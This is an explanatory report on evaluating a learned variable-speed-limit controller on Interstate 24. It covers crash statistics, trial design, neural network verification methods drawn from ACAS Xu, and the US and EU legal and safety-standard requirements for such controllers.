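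Measured compliance doesn't show how much the signs influence drivers. Gu and Han found median compliance above 80% in the second-slowest lane and close to 100% in the slowest. Both figures are far above the 5% that the developers assumed in training, but they also count traffic stuck in a jam as compliant. The informative cases are those where the signs show 40 or 50 while the road is still clear, and Gu and Han don't report those separately. Most of their compliance data, from September 2023 to April 2024, also predate the policy.

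Castro and Barbour interpret the lower westbound speeds as evidence that motorists complied, but there was also 8% more traffic, which would probably have lowered speeds anyway.

### Did crashes fall more under the policy than under the rule?

None of the main crash results can show whether the learned policy did better than the rule, because they include the policy without separating the two. The policy ran the signs for about 28% of the developers' "after" year and about two thirds of the university's two years. Zhang and colleagues say they pooled the algorithms to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects. Gu and Han say they did not evaluate the AI-based system because it was deployed in late summer 2025, although by the developers' account the policy had been running the signs since March 2024.

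They also don't separate the effect of the speed limits from that of other factors. The same gantries show lane closures, which may prevent crashes by moving drivers out of a blocked lane early. The average time to clear an incident also fell by 20% in the state's data, and shorter blockages leave less time for secondary crashes.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is the state's breakdown by phase. Castro and Barbour compared each phase with the average of the same months in two earlier years:

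| Phase | Controller | Crashes, baseline | Crashes, actual | Change | Change in rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | Rule | 448 | 369 | −18% | −17% |
| September 2023 to February 2024 | Rule | 827 | 822 | −1% | 0% |
| March to December 2024 | Policy | 1,528 | 1,283 | −16% | −23% |

Crashes fell by 7% across the two phases under the rule combined, compared with 16% under the policy. Relative to the baselines, there were about 10% fewer crashes under the policy than under the rule. If crashes were independent events at a steady rate, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

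However, the two phases under the rule differ from each other by even more. Crashes fell by 18% in the first and 1% in the second, although the same kind of controller ran the signs. Something other than the choice between rule and policy must have caused that gap, such as weather, changes to the rule, or drivers slowing down for unfamiliar signs in the first summer. Such factors could also explain the policy's good result. The phases also have no comparison roads.

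The cost of crashes fell by 30% and 18% in the phases under the rule but rose by 14% under the policy, from $235.6 million to $268.0 million. Castro and Barbour attribute the rise mainly to serious injuries. But there were only three more serious-injury crashes, worth $3.8 million, and one fewer fatal crash, worth $13.2 million. The reported rise would require about 170 more minor-injury crashes in a period with 245 fewer crashes overall. An error in the calculation seems more likely than a real increase in harm.

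### How many years of crashes would it take?

Even the developers' comparison of a year with signs and a year without is too small to be conclusive. Suppose that crashes with active signs are independent events at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The standard deviation of a count is then the square root of its expected value. At 18.4 and 15.8 crashes a month, the two yearly totals are about 221 and 190. The difference, measured in standard errors, is

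z = (221 − 190) / √(221 + 190) ≈ 1.5

The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96. A difference this large would appear about one time in eight if the signs had no effect. The data are compatible with effects from a 29% fall to a 4% rise.

Comparing two controllers is harder, because both warn drivers and the difference between them is likely to be smaller than the difference between signs and no signs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction by a share d at the usual threshold, an evaluator needs about this many crashes under the worse controller:

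N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 − d) / d²

At 15.8 relevant crashes a month, this gives:

| True difference between controllers | Crashes needed under the worse one | Years under each controller |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 148 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 353 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 7.9 |
| 5% | 6,115 | 32 |

If one controller prevents 10% more crashes than the other, detecting the difference on this road would take about eight years under each, or sixteen in total, and the team would have replaced the software many times by then.

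A more complete crash count would shorten the time needed to detect a difference in crashes between the controllers, but only if the signs can affect the additional crashes. The state's database has about 700 rear-end crashes a year on I-24. If a better controller prevented 10% of them, about two years of data under each controller might be enough. But many of those crashes happen when the signs are inactive, so the total would fall by less and the difference would take longer to detect.

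The formula also assumes that the two periods differ only by chance. The state's first two phases suggest that this assumption is far too optimistic when one controller runs after the other.

### Alternating the controllers

A better design would pair matching days, such as consecutive Tuesdays, and randomly assign the rule to one day and the policy to the other. Both would then face the same mix of seasons, traffic growth and roadworks, and over many pairs the weather would even out too. The switch could happen at night, when most signs show the normal limit and no queue carries over from one controller to the other.

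This would also respect the state's wish to keep the signs on, since drivers would get warnings every day. Because both controllers would run the signs, the evaluators could measure how drivers respond to each, which wasn't possible for the rule in the June 2024 comparison.

Alternating controllers doesn't produce more crashes to count, so a 10% difference would still take sixteen years to detect on one road. It would be more practical to measure something that happens more often, such as hard braking near the tail of a queue, which a team could count because the I-24 MOTION cameras record each vehicle's path. If drivers braked hard there 100 times a morning on the camera stretch (an invented figure), the 1,490 events in the table would take 15 mornings to collect under each controller. Real mornings vary more than the formula assumes, so the trial might need several months, but not years.

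Travel time would be feasible as well. If the average peak trip varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 minutes (also invented), the number of days needed under each controller to detect a difference of 2 minutes would be

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4 / 2)² ≈ 63

That is about six months of weekdays in total. Comparing matched days, such as Tuesdays with Tuesdays, would reduce the number further if those days tend to resemble each other.

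Hard braking is only an indirect measure of crash risk, and a controller could reduce it without preventing the worst collisions. A trial on more roads could measure crashes directly in less time. Gu and Han recommend similar signs for I-40 in Knoxville, I-65 near Nashville and I-24 in Chattanooga. If each of these corridors had as many relevant crashes as this one, and all four alternated their controllers, the trial would take four years instead of sixteen. Tennessee could plan it before installing the signs, which would also let the state collect a proper baseline.

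Operators find some crashes by looking at where the signs have changed, so a controller that changes the signs more often could appear to have more crashes just because staff notice more of them. The evaluators would avoid most of this bias by counting crashes from police reports or camera recordings.

Alternating the controllers daily can't measure slow changes in drivers' trust in the signs. If commuters learn to ignore the signs because of one controller's false warnings, they will ignore them on the other controller's days too. Testing for that would require running each controller for several months at a time, or using different controllers on different roads.

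## Can its behaviour be established for traffic it has never seen?

The controller's behaviour in unseen traffic can be established only in part. The network that chooses the limits is small enough for a computer to work out its answer to every reading it could receive, including readings no real traffic has produced yet. Nobody can do this for the whole highway, where 34 westbound gantries, thousands of drivers and the weather interact for hours. The old speed-matching algorithm has the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the traffic, not the neural network.

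The policy has handled some traffic that was missing from its training. The simulated jam it learned from contained no crashes and no deliberately created stop-and-go waves. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on live data from January 8, 2024, it lowered the speed limits in steps ahead of several early-morning waves and responded sensibly to a crash at about 9:10 a.m.

The test lasted one morning and the network did not control the signs, so it is weak evidence, but there is a plausible reason why the network worked. Its inputs are four sensor readings and one speed limit, and the tail of a queue produces much the same five numbers whatever caused the queue. However, the network can't tell two situations apart if they produce the same five numbers but call for different limits.

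### Running every reading through the network

Suppose that speeds come in whole miles per hour from 0 to 80 and occupancies in whole percentages. Each of the two sensors then has 81 possible speeds and 101 possible occupancies, and the next gantry can show five limits. The number of possible inputs is

81 × 101 × 81 × 101 × 5 ≈ 335 million

The network needs about 4,900 multiplications for each input, or 1.6 trillion for the whole grid. A computer that does 10 billion a second would finish in under three minutes. The 34 million decisions from the policy's first six months on the road could have covered at most a tenth of the grid, even if no two had been alike.

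The mask and the speed-matching guard use the same five numbers, so one run can cover them as well. Many of the input combinations are physically impossible, such as 80 mph at 100% occupancy, but a broken sensor could report them.

Engineers could then search the results for suspicious answers:

- traffic is crawling and the sign shows more than 30
- traffic slows by 1 mph and the limit goes up
- a tiny change in one reading moves the limit from 30 to 70

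The first search will probably find failures. In simulation, the version with the mask failed to show 30 mph at speeds of 35 mph or less about 20 times per run in scenario A, 17 times in B and 31 times in C. Those counts don't distinguish traffic moving at 34 mph, where a limit of 40 does little harm, from traffic moving at 5 mph, but the grid would.

It could also expose a side effect of training with penalties instead of the mask. The same weights handle every situation, so penalizing a high limit in one can also make high limits less likely in situations that never came up in training. The policy might therefore post needlessly low limits there.

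The grid gives a single answer per input only if the policy always picks its highest-scoring limit. During training, a policy of this kind picks limits at random, favouring those with higher scores, so that it keeps exploring. Zhang and colleagues write that the mask restricts "action sampling" to legal limits, but this does not establish whether the policy still picks at random on the road. The Lab-Work code includes a script that recomputes the limits for one recorded morning, about 20,400 decisions. Running it twice and comparing the outputs would be a quick first check. If the policy does pick at random, the grid has to store five probabilities per input. Even unlikely limits would matter, because at 192,960 decisions a day, a limit with a probability of 1 in 100,000 at every decision would appear about twice a day.

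Another weakness is that real readings are averages, such as 43.7 mph, which fall between the grid points. A finer grid narrows these gaps but cannot eliminate them. The simplest remedy is to round every reading to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network. The grid then describes the policy completely. Rounding changes a speed by at most half a mile per hour, which is probably less than the sensor's error. Engineers could also store the network's outputs in a table of about 335 MB and correct a bad entry by hand, without retraining.

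### A precedent from aviation

Researchers have spent almost a decade checking a set of networks much like this one, built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu looks up its advice in large tables, based on the position and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder) and the speeds of both. To save memory, engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

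| | I-24 policy | One ACAS Xu network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 5 |
| Outputs | 5 speed limits | 5 pieces of advice (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side) |
| Hidden units | 128 | 300 |
| Adjustable numbers | About 4,900 | About 13,300 |

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for proving properties of these networks for every input in a range, including inputs between grid points. Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. If engineers knew which of these happened at each unit, the network would reduce to a linear formula that standard software could check. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. To avoid checking them all, the Reluplex program first allows values that violate the ReLU rule, then corrects them one unit at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only when a unit needs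 repeated correction. Often, it had to split on only about 10% of the units.

The program searches for an input that violates the property. If it can show that none exists, the property holds. These are four of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | 42 | Proved for all 42 |
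| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in the time allowed |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The last result was a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to fix it by retraining. The property behind the 35 violations in the second row turned out to be too strict. Those violations were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away.

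### Faster tools and their limits

Newer tools mostly work with bounds. Suppose a unit computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and y between 0.3 and 0.5. Its value lies between 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so its output after the ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. The tool carries such bounds through the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for a limit of 30 is higher than the highest possible score for any other limit, the tool has proved that 30 scores highest for the whole range of inputs. Otherwise, it splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again.

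α,β-CROWN, which won the latest annual competition for such tools, works this way. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams entered. Two of the tools, NNV and n2v, come from Vanderbilt, but Zhang and colleagues don't mention using either on the I-24 policy.

ACAS Xu remains one of the competition's benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists four properties to check on all 45 networks and six more to check on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. Under the 2026 rules, the time limits for a whole benchmark can total at most six hours. In 2017, the proofs for one property took 4.6 days. It should therefore be feasible to verify a network as small as the I-24 policy, although Ladner and colleagues still call neural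 network verification in general an open problem.

Rounding errors are one reason for caution, because many tools reason about exact numbers while a computer rounds after every step. Under earlier competition rules, two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct, because the organizers allowed a small tolerance when they checked violations. They tightened the check in 2026 but acknowledge that cases very close to a boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network. The grid has an advantage here because engineers can run it on the production software.

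Units can cause errors too. Engineers think in miles per hour, but the network receives numbers between 0 and 1. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) discusses this gap for ACAS Xu and offers a way to check properties in their original units. Suppose the I-24 software divides speeds by 80, but a tester assumes it divides by 70. A proof meant for traffic at 35 mph would then apply to traffic at 40 mph instead.

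A yes-or-no proof is also of little use for a property already known to fail for some inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of an unsafe output, and ACAS Xu is one of its tests. For I-24, such a method could bound how often a sign shows a limit above 30 mph when traffic is crawling. But the bounds depend on how often each input occurs, and those frequencies change in unfamiliar traffic.

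### Who checks the property?

A proof is useful only to the extent that the property it proves is useful. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the original tables. The five tables have nearly 90 million entries each, so together they are larger than the I-24 grid. The researchers converted them into decision diagrams, which merge identical branches. This shrank each table from 944 MB to less than 3 MB without changing any advice.

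Several of the 2017 properties turned out to be false for some of the tables. One of them requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues had proved it for one network, but it fails in two of the five tables. Both results can be right, because that network covers only one kind of previous advice. Someone still has to decide whether to change the tables or the property, which no verification tool can do.

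Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks gave the same advice as the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where no turn was necessary, but in only 57% to 70% of the states that called for a turn. An overall average would obscure this difference because states that need no turn are so common. I-24 has the same imbalance, since its signs show the normal limit for most of the day.

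The I-24 policy learned from rewards instead of imitating an approved design, so engineers have no reference table against which to count its deviations. They have to write down what they want for each kind of input. Showing 30 mph over a standing queue is an easy choice, but reasonable people could disagree about the right limit for traffic moving at 44 mph with free-flowing traffic ahead.

### Turning the network into a readable tree

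A different approach is to make the policy readable. In policy distillation, engineers record the network's answers to many inputs and fit a decision tree that imitates them. A very simple tree for I-24 might look like this:

1. If traffic here is slower than 35 mph, show 30.
2. Otherwise, if the next gantry shows 50 or less, show 10 mph more than it does.
3. Otherwise, show 70.

This tree is invented, and a faithful one would be larger. Zhang and colleagues list distillation as future work that could reveal the policy's internal logic. If a small tree could imitate the policy almost perfectly, the controller might not need a neural network.

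An agency could use the tree as an explanation and leave the network in control, but the explanation would be wrong wherever the two disagree. With 5.8 million decisions a month, a tree that agrees with the network 99% of the time still disagrees 58,000 times. Because most decisions are easy, even a tree that always outputs 70 would have a high rate of agreement. With the grid, engineers can compare the tree and the network on all 335 million inputs and look separately at those where the network outputs less than 70.

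The other option is to put the tree in control. Its disagreements with the network would then no longer matter, but it would need its own tests in simulation and on live data. It is uncertain whether the tree would perform as well as the network. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) says that earlier attempts to distil policies into trees left "much to be desired", and instead trains small trees directly by reinforcement learning. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues work on trees for systems with several agents, a setting closer to a row of gantries. They point out that a readable substitute has to perform well and run efficiently to act on its own.

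A controller's logic can be checkable without being readable. A program can completely check the exact decision diagrams for ACAS Xu, but they come to about 1.5 million lines of code, too many for an engineer to read.

### From one decision to a whole rush hour

None of these methods covers what happens when drivers respond. One sensor can report 81 × 101 = 8,181 combinations of speed and occupancy, so 34 sensors allow about 10¹³³ patterns at a single moment. A rush hour has hundreds of these moments, and what follows each one also depends on drivers' reactions and the state of the road, so no computer can check every possibility for any controller.

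ACAS Xu shows why the sequence matters, because each piece of advice can look reasonable while the series still leads to a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that most research had checked single decisions instead of whether aircraft avoid each other. They worked backwards from collisions to see which earlier states could lead there. They found the compressed prototype unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight.

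Bak and Tran's method is a form of reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system can get into under stated assumptions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) makes the same case for including how the aircraft move, and combines reachability with checks of the network. For a highway, engineers would need a traffic model with limits on what drivers can do. Even a rough one allows a useful argument. Take a queue that is growing from gantry E upstream towards D, half a mile away:

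1. The tail of the queue moves at no more than 12 mph, so it takes at least two and a half minutes to get from E to D.
2. E's sensor is at the gantry or a little beyond it. Two minutes after the tail has passed the sensor, the 90-second average contains only slow traffic.
3. Whenever the reading is below 30 mph, E shows 30.
4. When E shows 30, the mask keeps D at 40 or less.

If traffic in the queue is slower than 30 mph, D therefore shows 40 mph or less before the tail arrives, leaving about half a minute for delays in the data link. This holds for any traffic that meets the assumptions, whether or not it has ever occurred.

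Each step needs a different kind of evidence. The grid can test step 3, and if that step fails for some inputs, engineers can enforce it with one more fixed rule. Step 4 holds for every input. Step 1 is an assumption about traffic. The formula used earlier for the Dutch A12 gives a tail speed of about 11 mph if 1,850 vehicles per hour in each lane arrive at 66 mph and stop at a density of 200 per mile (an invented figure). In heavier traffic, the tail could move faster than 12 mph.

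The guarantee is also limited. A crash just beyond D can send a queue past D before any reading changes, and the guarantee does not ensure that drivers slow down.

### Searching for failures

Where proof is impossible, engineers can search for failures. In a scenario search, a program varies conditions in a traffic simulator, such as where a crash happens, how many lanes it blocks, how heavy traffic is and how quickly drivers react. After each run it calculates a score, for example the number of vehicles that met a queue after passing a sign showing more than 40. It then changes the conditions to try to make the score worse.

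Such guidance matters because random tests are unlikely to find rare problems. If one scenario in 10,000 goes badly wrong, engineers need about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The team compared controllers in 150 simulation runs.

A search that finds no failures proves little, because the program may not have tried the conditions that cause one. Any failure it does find needs review, since the fault may lie in the simulator instead of the controller. For instance, simulated drivers might brake in a way that no real driver would. But engineers can replay a discovered failure, fix it and add it to the tests for every later release. The I-24 papers don't report a search of this kind.

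### Ice, evacuations and other unfamiliar traffic

A search has to start from a list of conditions that could cause trouble. The team's three simulated scenarios included none of these:

| Condition | What the network would receive | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | Often ordinary speeds and occupancies | Whether the usual warning comes early enough |
| Evacuation | Dense, slow traffic over most of the road for many hours | Whether drivers still take a sign seriously after hours at 30 |
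| Failed or biased sensor | Wrong readings, many of them plausible | How many gantries upstream show a wrong limit, and for how long |
| Work zone | Slow traffic at an unusual place, with no information about closed lanes | How drivers respond to a temporary maximum and changing limits together |
| Many automated vehicles | Unusual pairs of speed and occupancy, if these vehicles keep different distances | How strongly traffic slows when most vehicles obey at once |

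Sensor faults are the easiest to study. To simulate a radar unit that reads 15 mph too high, engineers can add 15 mph to every speed in the grid and count how often the limit changes. The software that selects the sensor also needs a test. Zhang and colleagues explain that when several sensors lie between two gantries and their occupancies differ, the software uses the sensor with the highest occupancy. A single unit that wrongly reports dense traffic can therefore determine its gantry's inputs.

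The controller's behaviour is harder to establish for automated vehicles, because they could change how traffic responds to the signs. If nearly all of them kept exactly to the limit, the feedback between signs and traffic would be much stronger than with today's drivers. The team simulated 50% and 100% compliance, but with ordinary simulated drivers.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can detect readings that differ from anything in the training data. This is fairly simple with four sensor readings. Engineers mark every cell of the grid that came up in training, and the software raises an alarm when live readings fall in an unmarked cell. It could then alert an operator or return control of the signs to the old rule. The alarm can't be too sensitive, since false alarms on 0.1% of decisions would mean about 190 a day. Zhang and colleagues don't describe a live alarm for I-24.

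Such an alarm would miss the most dangerous cases if their readings look normal. On an icy morning, traffic might move at 45 mph with an occupancy of 12%, just as on a busy dry day. If ice reduces tyre grip to a seventh of its dry value (assumed, but realistic), a car at 40 mph needs more than 500 feet to stop instead of about 75. The network would choose the same limits in both cases, because none of its inputs measures the weather. Testing on the five inputs cannot reveal the danger, so the agency would have to add a temperature or road-surface sensor, or rely on operators.

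*Investigating Cybersecurity Issues in Active Traffic Management Systems* (Khattak, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate monitor that guards against false data on a simulated 1.5-mile stretch of Interstate 66 in Virginia, where signs open and close lanes. The monitor used backup data to work out what the signs should show and compared this with the traffic management system's choice. If the two differed, the signs switched to the monitor's choice. The system raised average speed to 60 mph, a simulated attack cancelled this gain, and the monitor brought speed back to 59 mph.

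The same idea could work on I-24, with the old rule as the monitor and cameras supplying its data instead of radar. But the two controllers would often disagree for harmless reasons, since one responds faster than the other. A practical alarm would have to react only to large disagreements that last, such as 70 mph against 30 mph for several minutes. Khattak and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty because their signs followed a fixed decision tree.

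### How long without a failure is long enough?

The remaining option is to wait and see. Take a serious failure, such as a sign that shows 70 over a standing queue for ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether this has happened. If it hasn't, the formula used earlier for software crashes applies here too. It follows from the probability of seeing no failure in N hours when failures strike at random at an average rate of λ per hour:

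e^(−λN)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λN) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/N, or about 3/N.

| Time without a failure | Hours | Upper bound per hour | Failures could still come as often as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks, roughly one software release | 1,176 | 2.6 in 1,000 | Every 16 days |
| Six months | 4,416 | 7 in 10,000 | Every 2 months |
| 34 years | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Every 11 years |

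One failure in those 34 years would extend the wait for the same bound to about 54 years. Ten similar highways running the same policy could cut the wait to a tenth, but only if they have the same kinds of traffic. Strictly, the wait also starts over with each new release, unless engineers can show that it makes the same decisions as the old one. The grid would make that comparison easy for the network itself.

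Counting decisions instead of hours doesn't help. With 34 million decisions and no failure, the bound is about 9 in 100 million per decision. The system makes about 8,000 decisions an hour, so the hourly bound is the same 7 in 10,000 as before.

All of these figures assume that future traffic will resemble past traffic. The six months that Zhang and colleagues analysed ran from March 8 to September 8, so they contain few if any hours of ice. For ice, N is close to zero and the formula gives no useful bound. The open-loop test covered part of a winter, but drivers were following the old rule's limits during that test.

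If the road is icy for 40 hours a year (an invented figure), showing that the policy fails no more than once in 1,000 icy hours would take 3,000 such hours, or 75 years. An agency can avoid most of that wait by having operators lower the maximum speed limit whenever ice is likely. It then needs much less evidence of how the policy behaves on ice, but it needs much more evidence that the operators act in time. The agency can practise that response with them every winter.

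## What do laws and safety standards require of a learned road controller?

American law regulates speed limit signs in detail but barely regulates the program that chooses the speed limits. European Union (EU) law is stricter, and from December 2027 it will probably require road authorities to treat a controller like the one on I-24 as high-risk AI. Neither legal system limits how often a controller may post a wrong speed limit. Engineering standards do set failure rates, but their methods work poorly for neural networks.

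### Who may change a speed limit?

In the United States, state legislatures set statutory speed limits for whole classes of road, such as freeways. An authorized agency can set a different limit for a particular stretch after an engineering study, which should consider the road's design, at least 12 months of crash data and the speeds of free-flowing traffic. The Federal Highway Administration's national sign manual requires every speed limit sign to show a limit set in one of these two ways.

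The manual also permits variable signs if they show "the appropriate speed limit" at the proper times and places. It refers agencies to its general guidance for judging what is appropriate. For freeways, that guidance recommends a limit within 5 mph of the 85th-percentile speed, the speed that 85% of drivers in free-flowing traffic don't exceed.

This guidance suits a fixed sign better than a queue warning. In the earlier example, gantry D shows 40 mph because of a queue half a mile ahead, while traffic at the gantry flows at 66 mph. An agency may depart from the guidance for reasons such as crash history, but its study has to justify slowing drivers for a queue they can't see yet.

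No engineer can study each of the 192,960 speed limits that I-24 posts in a day, so in practice a study has to justify the procedure that produces them. The speed-matching algorithm is short enough that a study could include all of it on one page. If the controller is a neural network, the study could identify the single file that holds the frozen network, the fixed rules around it and the test results. The manual accepts "expert systems" as tools within a study and warns agencies to be aware of their limitations. However, these tools advise an engineer and don't post limits themselves.

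State law matters as much as the manual. Colorado's transportation department (CDOT) attaches excerpts from state statutes and a draft policy directive to its guide for variable speed limits on Interstate 70.

### Indiana's ban

A variable speed limit controller can become illegal even if it works well. Indiana's transportation department installed variable limits on the southeastern part of I-465, the ring road around Indianapolis. In 2025 the legislature raised the limit on most of I-465 from 55 to 65 mph (Indiana Public Media, 2025), but the variable signs could still show less than 65. Clark (2026) explains in *Why Indiana Is Banning Variable Speed Limit Signs* that supporters of a ban thought the department had overstepped its authority.

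The ban is a single subsection of the Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1200* (2026). It forbids the department to implement variable speed limits or use electronic variable speed limit signs. By the account in Burke (2026), in *New Indiana Law Requires English Proficiency For CDL Drivers*, the governor signed the act on March 12, 2026, and this part took effect immediately. (Clark gives July 1, which is the date for many of the act's other sections.)

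The claim that the department overstepped its authority is hard to reconcile with the old statute, which let it change a limit after an engineering and traffic investigation. The statute apparently mentioned "varying weather conditions" and "fixed or variable signs", and the 2026 act seems to delete that wording. The lawmakers' better argument is probably that they had just voted for 65 mph, and an agency's software could override that democratic decision at any time.

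According to Clark, Purdue University researchers evaluated the signs and found them effective, but this didn't settle the dispute. The department has switched the signs off but left them standing in case it can use them again. The ban applies to threshold rules and neural networks alike. An agency that wants to use either should first get explicit authority to set limits below the statutory one, because testing can't replace that authority.

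### When is a speed limit controller high-risk AI?

The EU's AI Act, which dates from 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it meets either of these tests:

- its developer intends it to protect people or property from harm
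- people or property would be in danger if it failed or malfunctioned

An AI system that only optimizes performance or improves efficiency has no safety function under the new wording. The I-24 controller would pass the first test because its main aim is to prevent crashes. SPECIALIST, the Dutch algorithm for dissolving traffic waves, might fail the first test but could still pass the second, because its lower speed limits sometimes cause new jams, and drivers can crash into the back of a jam.

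The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not a platform that analyses traffic without triggering any changes. A program that posts speed limits by itself is much closer to the AI that adjusts traffic lights.

An agency might still escape the rules in two ways. First, under the draft, assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so an agency with a rule-based controller on standby might argue that its learned policy isn't a safety component. That argument would be weak if both controllers relied on the same radar, because one faulty sensor could mislead both.

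The draft also covers only operators that a member state has formally identified as critical under a directive on the resilience of essential services. The same controller could therefore be high-risk on one country's motorways but not on a neighbouring country's. Operators don't have to disclose this status to suppliers, so a supplier may not know which rules apply to its product.

The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and predate the July 2026 amendments. Their test is whether the AI directly protects the "physical integrity" of the infrastructure, which fits speed limits poorly because they mainly protect drivers. The amended definition refers to persons and property instead, which makes it easier to include a speed limit controller.

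### What would the provider and the operator have to show?

The AI Act divides the duties between a provider, who develops the system or has it developed under its own name, and a deployer, who uses it. A road authority that commissions its own controller could be both. These are the main duties, with examples of what they could mean for speed limits:

| Duty | Who | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Provider | List hazards such as a 70 over a standing queue, reduce them and test what remains |
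| Use suitable data | Provider | Show that training and test data represent the road |
| Keep documentation and logs | Both | Record which version posted which limit, and from which readings |
| Allow human oversight | Both | Give trained operators a way to overrule or stop the controller |
| Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness | Provider | State how often it warns drivers of a queue, and how it handles a failed sensor |
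| Monitor the system in use and report serious incidents | Both | Investigate a pile-up that followed a wrong limit |

The data requirement is hard to apply to a policy that learned in a simulator, because there was no fixed dataset to inspect. The sensible reading is that the simulator must represent the road, which would make the uncalibrated drivers in I-24's simulator difficult to defend.

The Act doesn't define "appropriate" accuracy for a speed limit. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, and delays in writing them are one reason the European Union postponed the rules. The provider also assesses its own compliance, so an EU declaration of conformity for a speed limit controller would be the provider's own statement. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, which include road traffic, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor.

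The rules for road traffic apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. A controller already in service by then falls under them only after a significant change to its design. But if it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

Suppose a European road authority switches on a learned controller in June 2027. If it never changes the design, it has until August 2030 to comply. If it adds new inputs and a larger network in 2028, it probably has to comply at that point. The effect of retraining the same network is less clear, because the amendment refers to changes in design and doesn't mention weights. At the pace of I-24's software releases, that question could come up within months.

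### What applies in the United States?

The United States has no equivalent for state highways. The systems engineering rule for federally funded projects, 23 CFR 940, applies to a learned controller just as it applies to any other traffic software. The guidance that deals with AI is mostly voluntary or doesn't bind a state highway department:

- The Department of Homeland Security published safety and security guidelines for AI in critical infrastructure in 2024. Operators can choose whether to follow them.
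- In December 2025, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad published principles for AI in operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. They recommend testing, human oversight and a safe way to fail.
- The standards agency NIST has had a framework for managing AI risks since 2023. It helps organizations identify, measure and manage risks but leaves the acceptable level to them. Its 2024 profile for generative AI is about systems that produce text or images, so it is of little use for a network that chooses between five speed limits.
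- The White House budget office issued binding rules in 2025 for "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. They bind federal agencies, not Tennessee.

States can write their own rules. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires a risk management policy where AI controls a critical infrastructure facility. A state can also set conditions for its own highway without a new law by putting them in its contract with the developer, including a maximum rate of missed warnings and a duty to publish outages. The federal government could attach similar conditions to grants like the one for I-24's decision support software.

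### Why does IEC 61508 fit a neural network badly?

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on electronics and software doing their job. Engineers first identify a safety function, such as "stop the machine when someone opens the guard". They then use the risk to choose one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that operates continuously, the levels mean this:

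| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Demonstrating even the weakest SIL 1 rate through operation alone would take the 34 failure-free years calculated earlier. The standard doesn't require this of developers of new software. It distinguishes between random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can estimate from component data, and systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or code. Software has only systematic failures, so the standard requires a disciplined process to prevent them. Developers trace every requirement to the code that fulfils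 it, review the code and measure how much of it their tests have run.

These methods lose much of their value with a neural network. An engineer can trace the 10 mph step-down requirement to one line in the mask, but no particular weight in the I-24 policy corresponds to "warn drivers of a queue". Test coverage is even less informative. The program does the same multiplications and additions for every sensor reading, so processing a single reading runs almost every line of the network's code. A test suite could reach 100% statement coverage after testing just one of the 335 million readings on the grid described earlier.

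The standard's tables also advise against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. That advice doesn't cover a policy that chooses speed limits, but it shows how cautious the standard is.

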